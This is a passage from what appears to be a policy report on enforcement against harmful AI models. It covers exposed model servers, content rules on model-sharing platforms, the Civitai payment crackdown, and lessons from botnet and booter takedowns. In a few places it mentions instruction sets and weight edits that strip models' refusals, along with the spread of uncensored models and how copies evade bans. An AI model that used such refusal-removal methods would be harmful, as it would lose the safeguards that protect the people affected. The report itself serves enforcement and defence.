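In September 2025, researchers at Cisco found more than 1,100 such servers through a search engine for internet-connected devices. About a fifth had models ready to respond to prompts. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 hosts in 130 countries. The two counts can't be used to measure growth, because SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days, while Cisco searched only briefly.

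The larger figure is also a poor estimate of how many servers were open at once. Home internet connections often change address, so one computer could be counted several times. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity that SentinelOne and Censys saw, and a monitoring unit should probably base its plans on that number.

Nearly half of the hosts had models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other services, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text. At least 201 hosts had a standard set of instructions meant to remove a model's refusals. That is only about one in 870, but this count leaves out models whose makers removed the refusals by altering the weights.

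Pillar Security, an AI security company, reported in January 2026 that it had recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers, and linked some of the activity to a marketplace reselling access. If such a service sends its customers' requests through someone else's server, the hosting provider's customer record will identify the victim. Investigators therefore need to examine the server's connection logs before they treat its owner as a suspect.

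Scanning has legal limits too. Reading the list of models that a server offers to every visitor carries fairly little risk, but sending the server a prompt uses the owner's computer without permission and may break hacking laws. A monitoring unit can compare the list with its census of uncensored models without sending any prompts.

The unit can then send each hosting provider a list of open servers on its network, and the provider can warn the owners without giving the unit their names. Many warnings will have no effect. When Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified network operators about insecure systems in 2016, detailed messages sent directly to the operators worked best, but most systems stayed insecure. The unit should therefore scan again after a few weeks and ask providers to phone the remaining owners, starting with those whose servers criminals are already using.

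## Setting and enforcing rules on model-sharing platforms

A model-sharing platform has the model file and its description, whereas a hosting provider often knows little about what runs on a rented server. The platform can remove both the file and the description without waiting for a court, and it can also ban models that the law allows.

### What the main platforms ban

Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang runs the chip company Nvidia, which agreed in September to buy the platform for $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to every model builder.

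Hugging Face forbids sexual content that involves minors or is made without consent. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to minimise the risk of it generating child abuse or pro-terror material (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*). The company added this duty after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned that Australians were using models from the platform to make abuse images, including images of real children. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

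None of this obliges Hugging Face to test a model before publishing it. The company scans every upload for malware, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that it was the only platform of those compared to scan comprehensively. These scans protect people who download the files, but don't check what the model can produce.

| Platform | Notable bans | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
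| Hugging Face | Sexual content involving minors or made without consent; malicious code | Malware scan at upload, then user reports |
| Civitai | Sexual content involving minors; all models of real people; some fetishes | Automated scans of text and images, then user ratings |
| GitHub | Sexual exploitation; terrorist content | User reports |
| ModelScope and LiblibAI (China) | Nearly all sexual content; political misinformation | ModelScope lets any user upload; little public detail on LiblibAI |
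| Ollama's registry | Little public information | Little public information |

GitHub may allow terrorist material for research or journalism if the uploader keeps it to a minimum and explains the context.

Hugging Face users who disagree with a decision can complain by email or go to a certified outside dispute body. The policy seems to set no deadline for a reply. Minor cases can be settled informally. In *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), a staff member tells an app's owner that the company flagged the app after a private report and will reinstate it once the owner cleans up its gallery. Mozilla usually lets the person who reported the content appeal too, which would help a monitoring body whose report a platform had rejected.

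Enforcement is much weaker than the written rules suggest. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face by asking each to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did. A letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a review of nearly 500 apps, of which 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked what users asked for. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that a French official had referred the matter to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator.

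### Image models offered for banned uses

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence on image models across platforms. On eight sites, it found 23,947 models that their makers advertised for uses that at least one major platform bans or restricts. Seven of the sites publish rules. The eighth, an archive that lists models from other sites, has no content policy.

The researchers sorted the seven sites' rules into 17 types of banned use and drew 99 search terms from them. Using these terms, they found 42,906 full models and adapters. They used GPT-5, a commercial language model, to check the titles, tags, descriptions and sample images, and kept the 28,948 that clearly generated images from text. They then used GPT-5 to label each of these with any banned uses it identified with the highest confidence.

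Two experts checked 500 random entries at each stage. GPT-5 had 100% precision and 90% recall in recognising image generators, then 88% precision and 94% recall in recognising banned uses. If the errors at each stage were independent, the two stages together caught about 84% of the relevant models among the candidates:

0.9015 × 0.9372 ≈ 0.84

That excludes any models the original searches missed. Some of GPT-5's errors were basic. For example, it labelled one model as political misinformation because the model's description told users not to use it for political manipulation.

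The "banned" label also covers models for uses that the site hosting them allows. The largest group, 17,499 entries, offers sexualised poses, which neither Civitai nor Hugging Face bans. Police would be more interested in the 1,105 entries involving minors in sexual contexts and the 935 that imitate real people.

The researchers tested 170 of the models. Images for a model's advertised use averaged 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.07 for images from the original models. But the original models' average seems to cover all the prompts, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. An advertisement is a good reason to examine a model, but it doesn't prove what the model can do.

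Wang and colleagues report that 9,760 entries (40.76%) were copies from another site, including all 8,318 entries on the archive. Without the archive, only 1,442 of 15,629 entries (9%) were labelled as copies. Copying between ordinary platforms therefore seems much less common than copying overall, though some copies may be unlabelled.

According to the study's abstract, 11.99% of models were still accessible after a ban. In the detailed results, this figure is 997 of the archive's 8,318 entries, all originally from Civitai. Those 997 entries make up about 4% of the full list. Neither percentage measures how often bans fail, because that would require knowing how many banned models the archive didn't have.

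Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after a rule change in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. These figures suggest that roughly a tenth survived there. Others may have survived on other platforms or on people's own computers.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

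Civitai tightened its rules in 2025, largely under pressure from payment companies. According to Civitai, they told it in January to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. On 23 April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

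Civitai's card processor withdrew in May. On 22 May, the site's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model based on a real person, including harmless ones, as a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment firms. The monthly number of users buying the site's currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 later that year. Civitai eventually opened a separate site that accepts ordinary card payments.

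The pressure also made Civitai improve its checks. At the start of 2025 it relied on text rules covering 18,000 concepts, and a new rule could take weeks of engineering. By April, staff could test a rule on hundreds of images and introduce it within hours, according to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). The company also uses software that recognises real people and works with Thorn, a charity that helps detect CSAM.

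Payment companies can force change quickly, but their priorities differ from those of the police. The April rules banned some lawful fetishes outright but left models of real people online, even though those models had identifiable victims. Payment pressure has little effect on volunteers who share files for free. A monitoring body can report an unlawful business to a payment company, but it shouldn't ask one to suppress lawful material that the body has no power to ban.

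### Did developers leave Civitai?

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, a large number of its models appeared on the archive. Wang and colleagues don't give the exact number, but their other figures imply at least 580 or so. Civitai had 451 new entries that month, while the archive accounted for 61.87% of new entries across all eight sites. Of the archive's new entries, 78.91% arrived on that one day:

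451 / (1 − 0.6187) ≈ 1,183 new entries, if no other site had any

1,183 × 0.6187 × 0.7891 ≈ 580 on 24 April

Bulk copying explains this better than the migration described by Wang and colleagues, who suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform. Everything on the archive comes from other sites, and only one Civitai model in the study has a description linking to the archive, compared with 318 that link to another rival. Developers who were moving would probably have told their users where to go.

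404 Media also found that volunteers had organised to copy Civitai's models, using software that uploaded them in batches. That report covers the following month, so it doesn't prove who made the April copies. Investigators could find out by comparing accounts and dates. If developers moved, their accounts should appear on the new site and their uploads to Civitai should fall, whereas if someone copied in bulk, models of many different ages should arrive together from a few accounts.

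Civitai had 451 new entries in April and 446 in May, which also suggests that most developers stayed. The steady total doesn't show that the April rules failed, because the study counts every sexualised pose and copied character, while the new bans covered a few narrow subjects. Uploads on those subjects could have almost stopped without changing the total much.

If developers stayed on Civitai, its account records are still the best place for police to look for them. If volunteers are ready to copy whatever a platform is about to delete, advance warning gives them time to do it. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed models of real people. That was considerate to people with lawful models, but a platform should remove an unlawful file before announcing anything.

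### Which checks work

**Scanning descriptions** takes little effort and catches people who advertise openly, but it works badly on copies. Wang and colleagues traced some of the archive's files to 942 pages on Hugging Face, and 80% of those pages had no description or an empty one. They also found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words, for example by replacing letters with digits.

Developers can also use scans to punish people who copy their models. Four developers added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' descriptions so that strictly moderated sites might remove any copies posted there.

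**Testing outputs** gives better evidence, especially when the platform runs the model. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether apps on Hugging Face can make nude images of people without their consent. A platform could run such a test before an app goes live and repeat it whenever the owner changes the model. The tester would need legal authority before testing suspected abuse-image generators.

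Filters can also block harmful images as a hosted model makes them. Wang and colleagues tried five filters on six models, with 34 harmful requests each. The best detected 96% of attempts, and a widely available one detected 17%. The study didn't report a test on harmless requests, so the best filter's false-alarm rate is unknown. It also found that two companies that run models for customers offered 3,930 of the study's models. Those companies could install filters that their customers can't switch off.

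**Identity checks** help investigators more than they prevent uploads. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity, but individuals can publish without one. Chinese law requires sites that let people publish information to verify users' real identities, yet LiblibAI had 1,708 models on the study's list. Checking only people who upload in bulk would be a sensible compromise, since just 424 accounts had uploaded the archived files that Wang and colleagues traced to Hugging Face.

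**Gated downloads** make users accept conditions before they get a model. On Hugging Face this often means clicking to share a username and email address with the model's author, as Longpre and colleagues explain. The record could help police trace someone who downloaded the model with a real account. But the model's author decides whether to add a gate, and someone distributing an illicit model has no reason to add one. Anyone who gets access to a gated model can also publish an ungated copy.

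**Shared hash lists** would help most against exact copies. The models of real people that reappeared on Hugging Face had generic names, which hid them from ordinary searches. But their files seem to have been unchanged, so Hugging Face could have found them with a list of hashes from Civitai. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share hashes and notify each other when they remove a model.

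A shared list should give the reason for each removal. Hugging Face might want to remove an abuse-image adapter that Civitai has banned, but not a lawful fetish model that Civitai dropped to satisfy a payment company. Each platform should also have a person check the entry, because one classifier's mistake could otherwise remove a lawful model from every platform. If the uploader wins an appeal, the platform that listed the file should send a correction to the others. Altered files will have new hashes, so platforms will have to compare weights to find them.

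### Should platforms host uncensored models?

The case for hosting uncensored models is that they have lawful uses, such as security testing, and that public access lets people study them. Hugging Face argues that access helps diverse groups assess a model's effects on society, and that open science also needs safeguards. Nvidia's Huang says open models strengthen cybersecurity and let organisations build on advanced AI without training it from scratch. His company profits when people run models on its chips, but he may still be right. A small security firm, for example, may have good reason to choose a model that it can run privately and that won't refuse to analyse an attack.

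Critics reply that this answer is inadequate because open models have become too capable. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a November conference that frontier capability was now available to anyone, whatever their intent, and later called uncensored models "certainly problematic". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July. Hugging Face removed one marketed for cyberattacks but left many others.

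Hugging Face bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Read broadly, this rule could cover any good coding model, since a user could ask it for malware. It makes more sense to apply the rule to models built or advertised for attacks, so that a general uncensored model could stay online.

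Critics are right that a platform can allow a model without promoting it. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy already lets it "unrank" content, which presumably makes that content less prominent. Unranking would be a reasonable response to a powerful uncensored model with no clear criminal purpose, because people would be less likely to come across the model by chance, but researchers who know what they need could still get it.

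### Removing originals, acting on redistributors or watching

Platforms should remove an unlawful original model quickly, before others copy it. This won't clear the whole market, because production is spread across many developers. Wang and colleagues identified 7,372 developers, only 14 of whom had made more than 100 of the listed models. If one developer keeps uploading unlawful models, closing the account may work better than deleting one file at a time.

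Deleting all the archived files stored on Hugging Face would affect at most 2,099 of the archive's 8,318 entries, or 25%. Acting on redistributors there looks attractive because so few accounts store the files, but more than two-thirds of the entries link to files on Civitai, which would also have to act.

Deleting whole collections would also remove a lot of lawful material. Two of the collections on Hugging Face hold the same 9,982 files, and Wang and colleagues identified 365 of these as offered for banned uses. Platforms should remove unlawful files individually and close a redistributor's account only if it keeps publishing such files after a clear warning.

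The 10a Labs findings on redistributors suggest that it is best to monitor lawful uncensored text models without removing them. Monitoring can also reveal businesses. Wang and colleagues linked accounts that shared order forms, websites or contact details, and one group of 668 models led to a price list and a record of 914 completed commissions. Most of the group's models concerned pornography and copyrighted characters, so police may have little interest in it, but the same method could identify someone who sells unlawful adapters. Platforms should not leave an abuse-image generator available in order to monitor it.

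### From report to removal to police

A platform that receives a report of a suspected abuse-image adapter could follow this procedure:

1. The monitoring body reports the file privately, giving its address, version, hash and the reason for suspicion. It should avoid the ordinary reporting menu on Hugging Face, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That could warn the uploader.

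2. A trained reviewer looks at the report the same day, without generating any images. Reports about children go first. At half an hour each, the 1,105 entries involving minors in Wang and colleagues' study would take about 550 hours to review, while the full list would take nearly 12,000.

3. If the suspicion is reasonable, the platform blocks downloads and shows visitors a neutral error message. It saves the page, upload history, account details and download records. It also needs an agreement with police on who may keep the file, because possession may be a crime.

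4. The platform sends the evidence to police straight away. An American platform must also report any apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A report about sample images should identify the adapter too, or investigators may miss the tool that made them.

5. Police get a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to ask for a delay in telling the uploader. The file stays blocked throughout. Any longer delay should need a court order or a senior officer's written reasons, depending on local law.

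6. The platform then explains its decision to the uploader and offers an appeal to someone who wasn't involved. It also tells the monitoring body the result. If the file turns out to be lawful and within the platform's rules, the platform restores it.

7. Once a reviewer has confirmed the violation, the platform removes exact copies and shares the hash with other platforms. If the uploader has other suspicious files, it reviews those before closing the account, so that it doesn't destroy evidence.

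8. The monitoring body searches for copies after a week and again after a month. It records how many removed files have reappeared, where, and how long each stayed online. Unlike the 11.99% in Wang and colleagues' study, those records would show what share of removed models survives.

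## Seizing services and deterring users

Removing a file from a platform doesn't stop a criminal service that runs on its own server. Police have closed many such services, and researchers have measured the effects most carefully for botnets and websites that sell online attacks. Those findings are a fair guide to the effects of closing a paid AI service, but a poor guide to stopping a model file that people have already copied.

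### How police take down a botnet

Emotet was a botnet that spread through infected email attachments. Its operators charged other criminals to install malware, including ransomware, on the computers it had infected. Authorities in eight countries took control of it in January 2021, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). An FBI agent had to explain the American part of the operation to a judge, so that part is unusually well documented.

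Investigators first work out which servers control the infected computers. Emotet had several hundred servers, and the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) describes three layers of them. The outer layer was mostly web servers hacked without their owners' knowledge. These passed messages to servers that the operators rented, and the innermost servers held the control panels. Each infected computer had a list of dozens of outer servers and tried to contact them about every 15 minutes. Closing a few outer servers would have achieved little, because the malware would have tried the next address.

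Police need legal authority in each country where they act. In the Emotet case, foreign police got into inner servers on their own territory. The FBI also sought warrants, in case a court decided that it was jointly responsible for changing files on thousands of American computers. One American judge can authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts, but each Emotet warrant lasted no more than 14 days, and the FBI applied four times in about a month.

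**Redirecting traffic.** Foreign police replaced the Emotet botnet's update file with their own, which infected computers downloaded as a normal update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers. These recorded each computer's network address so that someone could warn the owner, but passed nothing on to the criminals. Police redirect the domain names of some other botnets to a sinkhole, a server that harmlessly receives the infected computers' messages.

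**Cleaning infected computers.** The police file cut computers off from Emotet but didn't remove any ransomware or password stealers already on them. By 19 February, the file had reached about 2,000 American computers, although police had listed more than 45,000 as infected. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the file. Police had counted network addresses rather than computers, so some computers may have been listed more than once.

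The FBI told more than 20 American hosting providers about hacked servers on their networks and alerted authorities in more than 50 countries, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Tech Newsday reported in *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) that the police software uninstalled Emotet in April 2021. The software could do this only on computers it had reached. In 2023, the FBI redirected traffic from another botnet, Qakbot, and instructed infected computers to download an uninstaller, according to the Justice Department. Police had identified more than 700,000 infected computers.

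**Making arrests.** Seized servers may contain a list of customers. Operation Endgame, an international campaign begun in May 2024 against botnets and other malware services, obtained the customer database of a service that installed malware for a fee. Police used it to arrest some customers, visit others to talk to them and search homes, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. Operators are often harder to reach. In May 2025, the campaign led to international arrest warrants for 20 people, but these can be enforced only if a suspect enters a country willing to do so.

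### How quickly Emotet and Lumma recovered

Emotet was offline for almost ten months. It returned on 14 November 2021 with help from another botnet, TrickBot. By early March 2022, it had infected about 130,000 computers in 179 countries, according to *Emotet Redux* (2022), a report by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen.

That is 8% of the 1.6 million infected computers that police had identified before the takedown. The comparison exaggerates the damage because police counted infections over almost ten months and Black Lotus Labs over less than four. Per month, the new count was about a fifth of the old one, and even that figure is rough because the two counts used different methods. Emotet's operators had their control servers running in November but didn't gather many infected computers until mid-January. Losing their infected computers seems to have hurt them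 much more than losing the servers.

Lumma, a program that steals passwords and files and that its developers rent to other criminals, recovered much faster. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* says the company found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months of 2025. In May, an American court let Microsoft seize or block about 2,300 domains, and the Justice Department obtained warrants for five domains used to run the service. About 1,300 domains then led to Microsoft's sinkholes, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware*.

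*Back to Business*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that the number of its customers' accounts Lumma targeted dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level over June and July. Police never seized the main server, which was in a country beyond their reach. Lumma's developer wrote on a forum that the police had broken into it and erased its disks twice, including the backups. The operators then moved many of their domains away from Cloudflare, an American company, and used more hosts in Russia, which will probably make the next seizure harder.

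A leak appears to have hurt Lumma more than the seizure did. In autumn 2025, somebody published personal details of its alleged core members. Trend Micro saw a marked decline in Lumma's activity, and many customers left for its rivals Vidar and StealC. Lumma's activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October. Police shouldn't publish unproven accusations, but the episode suggests that customers care whether a seller has been identified. Naming operators in criminal charges might do more damage than taking their domains.

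Operation Endgame's organisers expect criminals to come back, so they repeat their takedowns. In May 2025, they took down some 300 servers and 650 domains, partly to disrupt groups that had re-emerged since the previous year. One target, the password stealer DanaBot, was active again about six months later, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

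The June 2026 round hit StealC, which had taken in some of Lumma's customers. Microsoft and its partners used civil court orders and notices to providers against StealC's American domains, while police and two non-profits, one of them Shadowserver, dealt with others abroad. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) describes warnings sent to network owners and national security teams about roughly 364,000 victims' network addresses. In the same round, police cleaned 14,971 websites that were spreading a different program. But login details for 1.4 million websites had leaked, so criminals could infect many more unless the owners changed their passwords.

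### What happened to attack-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, often for a few dollars a month. Like paid criminal AI services, booters sell subscriptions to people with little technical skill who couldn't easily do the work themselves, which makes them a closer comparison than botnets.

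Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two rounds of seizures. On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, they seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, which might have inclined them to call it a success, but their main finding is less favourable.

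Of the 48 booters targeted in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 targeted in May came back, half of them within 42 hours. Reopening took longer in May, but the operators had become quicker at the technical work. They typically had a working site within two hours of registering a new domain, compared with eight in December.

Most returning booters kept nearly the same name but lost most of their visitors. The new December domains settled at about 5,000 visits a day, whereas the seized ones had received 20,000 to 25,000. Vu and colleagues put the drop at 80% to 90%, although these rounded figures work out to 75% to 80%. The researchers counted visits to the seized domains directly, because police had redirected them to a page the team ran. For other sites, they used estimates from a web analytics company.

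To find out whether there were fewer attacks, the researchers compared four data sets covering two years. Two came from decoy servers that imitate the badly configured machines booters use to magnify their traffic. The third came from alerts at customers of Netscout, a company that helps block attacks. For the fourth, they visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded the number of attacks each claimed to have carried out.

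Attack numbers rise and fall anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary a lot from week to week. It estimates how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, then how far the count departed from that after the police acted. The model works on a logarithmic scale. For the decoy network called Hopscotch, the December coefficient was −0.499:

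e^(−0.499) ≈ 0.61

Attacks were therefore at about 61% of the expected level, a drop of 39%. The table shows the other December coefficients converted in the same way.

| Data set | Weekly attacks before and after December seizures | Drop estimated by the model | Clear effect in May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | No |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | No |
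| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | No |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | No |

Vu and colleagues put the fall in global attacks at 20% to 40%, lasting at most about six weeks. The estimates are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% drop to a 62% drop. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, and two of the four data sets show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers chose the length of the effect partly by testing which period fitted the data best, which can make an effect look stronger. They suggest treating the measured fall as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

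The May result doesn't rule out an effect. AmpPot's data give a best estimate of a 33% drop, with an interval from a 58% drop to a 9% rise. None of the other data sets shows a clear fall either, so the effect was probably small.

Attacks recovered even though the returning booters had lost most of their visitors, partly because the two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds. New small booters also appeared. Some orders came from programs that resell attacks automatically, a few of which kept sending requests to seized domains for months. A monitoring unit that judged this takedown only by visits to the closed services would have greatly overestimated its success.

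### Advertisements, fake sites and warnings

Police can also try to deter customers. Many booter users wrongly believe that buying an attack is legal, and few take precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized domains came through a known proxy, and none came through Tor, the software that hides users of dark markets. These users are fairly easy to identify and may be easy to deter.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds and seem to have stopped growth in attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, so the British results may be unusually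 good.

The NCA also built fake booters before the December 2022 seizures. Unlike the Dutch police who ran Hansa, it mainly wanted to make customers distrust the market rather than collect evidence. People who registered on a fake site got a warning instead of an attack, and officers visited a few of them in person. The sites received about 7,000 visits over two months. Traffic peaked at 1,234 visits on 30 December and almost stopped within about a week. The NCA revealed in March 2023 that it had run the sites. Forum users began warning one another about fake sites, so the operation may have spread distrust to people who never visited one.

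The researchers found some signs of a lasting change in attitudes. On one large hacking forum, people no longer commonly claimed that booters were legal, and more feared arrest than five years earlier. Two operators gave up openly after their booters stayed closed, and either tried to sell their assets or looked for freelance work. This evidence is weaker than the attack counts, because forum users who mention the police may not be typical customers.

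Police have since put more effort into warnings. In April 2026, 21 countries took part in an action week for Operation PowerOFF, the long-running international campaign against booters. According to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*, the results were more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, 53 domains taken down, 25 search warrants and four arrests. Police had obtained data on more than 3 million accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown*. They also bought search advertisements aimed at young people and had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results.

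These figures count police actions and don't measure how many people stopped. Police could have learned more by sending letters to a random half of the recipients first and to the rest two months later. If fewer people from the first group than the second appeared in the next seized database, that would be good evidence that letters work. A delay would be wrong for anyone suspected of serious harm but acceptable for most people who had only registered on a booter.

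Some services keep operating despite persistent enforcement campaigns. In September 2026, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, a booter reported to have more than 550,000 users. They had already seized another of its domains in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

### Which measures carry over to AI models

Police could cut Emotet off because infected computers kept contacting its servers for instructions, and they could disrupt booters because customers had to visit a website. A model file already on someone's computer can run without contacting a server or website, so what police can achieve depends mostly on how people get and run the model.

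| How people use the model | What authorities or companies can take away | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service running its own model | Domains, server, customer database | Many services return within days, with fewer customers |
| Wrapper around a commercial model | The operator's access to the AI company | The service stops until the operator finds new access |
| Downloadable file | Public copies | Fewer casual downloads; private copies survive |
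| Model run at home | A known suspect's computer | Almost no effect on other users |

These predictions are inferences from botnets and booters. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of a takedown of an AI service.

**Hosted services** most closely resemble booters. If Larch, the hypothetical fraud model, ran on a website with paying customers, police could seize the domain, copy the server and put up a warning page. They could then write to customers in the database and count visits to the page to see how many people were still trying to use the service.

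But Larch would be easier to rebuild than Emotet was. Emotet's operators had to infect thousands of computers again. Larch's operator only needs a backup of the model, which takes up about 16 gigabytes. A server with a one-gigabit connection can download that in a little over two minutes:

16 gigabytes × 8 bits = 128 gigabits

128 / 1 gigabit per second = 128 seconds

Seizing the model is useful as evidence but barely slows the operator down. Customers, a trusted name and a way to take payment are hard to replace. Police should try to seize all the operator's domains at once, including spares, and ask payment firms to act on the same day. If the server is with a bulletproof host abroad, police may get only the domains, and the service will probably return sooner.

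A fake fraud service could also weaken trust in real ones, but it should never produce a usable fraudulent message. A fake nudification site would also need to show its warning before anyone can upload a photograph, so that police don't collect pictures of victims.

**Wrappers** depend on a central service that an AI company controls. The company can cut off a wrapper without a seizure, using that central point against it much as Emotet's inner servers could be used against the botnet. A closed account is easier to replace than a retired model, though, so an operator with a supply of stolen keys might be back within hours. The AI company can make returning harder by looking for the same prompts and payment details on new accounts and closing those too.

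An operator could also switch from a commercial model to an altered open-weight one. The AI company could then no longer monitor the service, and customers might notice little difference if it writes simple scam messages. Investigators should test the service again after it returns instead of assuming it still works the same way.

Hardly any of the botnet procedure works for **downloadable files**. The police file reached computers infected with Emotet because the malware regularly downloaded updates. A model normally doesn't, and police cannot replace or disable a saved copy. Platforms can remove public copies and share their hashes. Search engines can hide pages that offer unlawful files, as they already do for booters.

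A platform that removes an abuse-image adapter could also show people who follow old links a page warning that making or sharing abuse images is a crime. The platform could count visits to the page and leave out the adapter's name, which might help people search for copies. While police are investigating the uploader, however, the platform should keep showing a neutral error message.

For **models run at home**, police have only advertisements and ordinary investigation. Advertisements make sense where the law is clear and users may not know it. For example, someone in England searching for a tool to undress a classmate in a photo could learn from an advertisement that making such an image is a crime. The NCA's experience suggests that a unit should run these advertisements continuously and compare results with a region where they don't appear.

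Advertisements and letters would be wrong for people who download general uncensored text models, because those models are lawful in most places. A police letter suggesting they are illegal would mislead the recipient and could frighten off security researchers. Warnings will probably also do little in communities that share abuse images, whose members generally know that they are breaking the law. These members are more likely to react to evidence that police can identify them, such as news of another member's arrest.

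### Is repeated disruption worth it?

The case for repeating takedowns is that small losses add up. Customers who lose their money may not subscribe again, and operators have to keep buying domains, moving servers and answering complaints. The least committed people are the most likely to leave. Vu and colleagues argue that reducing DDoS attacks from a mass-market crime to one committed by skilled individuals would be a success in itself. Takedowns also take little effort compared with policing the drug trade, which costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

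Some recent evidence supports this view. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported in September that DDoS attacks were becoming less frequent but more intense, and gave police some of the credit for the decline. That is roughly what one would expect if casual users were leaving and capable attackers were staying, but a smaller number of attackers can still do a great deal of damage.

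The case against is that the measured benefit is small and may shrink with repetition. Suppose a takedown cuts harm by 30% for six weeks, which is generous given the booter results:

0.30 × 6 / 52 ≈ 3.5% of a year's harm

Four equally successful takedowns a year would prevent about 14% of attacks. But the May 2023 seizures had no clear effect on attacks, so police can't assume that later takedowns will work as well as the first. Repeated takedowns may also teach operators how to recover. Booter operators got faster at setting up a working site on a new domain, and Lumma's operators moved to hosts that were less likely to cooperate. Each operation also takes investigators away from cases that might lead to an arrest or protect a victim.

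Taking down a hosted AI service could also make its remaining users harder to find, even if it reduces their number. Someone who loses access to a booter can't easily produce the same flood of traffic from a laptop, but a user of a hosted AI model may be able to run a similar one at home, where no company sees the requests. How many would switch is unknown. Most would probably look for another website first, since many customers pay for a hosted service because they don't want to set up a model themselves.

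Repeated takedowns seem worthwhile against hosted services that have many casual customers, especially if police can seize a customer database or stop harm to identifiable people. They are much harder to justify against a service whose few skilled customers already have copies of the model. In that case, police would probably do better to watch the service for a while and gather information, unless it is producing abuse images or helping with an attack already under way.

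## Coordinating across borders

Police often need evidence from abroad before they can seize a service or arrest its operator. Over half of criminal investigations now include a request for electronic evidence from another country, according to *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026) by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together.

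### One case, thirteen countries

Suppose the maker of Larch, the hypothetical fraud model, lives in Brazil. The maker keeps the model in a private repository on an American model-sharing platform and runs the paid service from a rented server in Sweden. The buyers live in ten other countries, including Germany, where police make a test purchase that leads them to the server.

German authorities can now get evidence from Sweden fairly quickly. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets them send an order straight to the hosting provider's registered contact. The provider must respond within 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency, according to the European Commission's *E-evidence*. Under the older European Investigation Order, getting evidence could take 120 days.

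German prosecutors can order the customer's name and payment details for any offence. They need a judge to order the server's contents, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* explains. Fraud carries up to five years in Germany, so Larch qualifies. Swedish authorities get a copy of that order and have 10 days to object.

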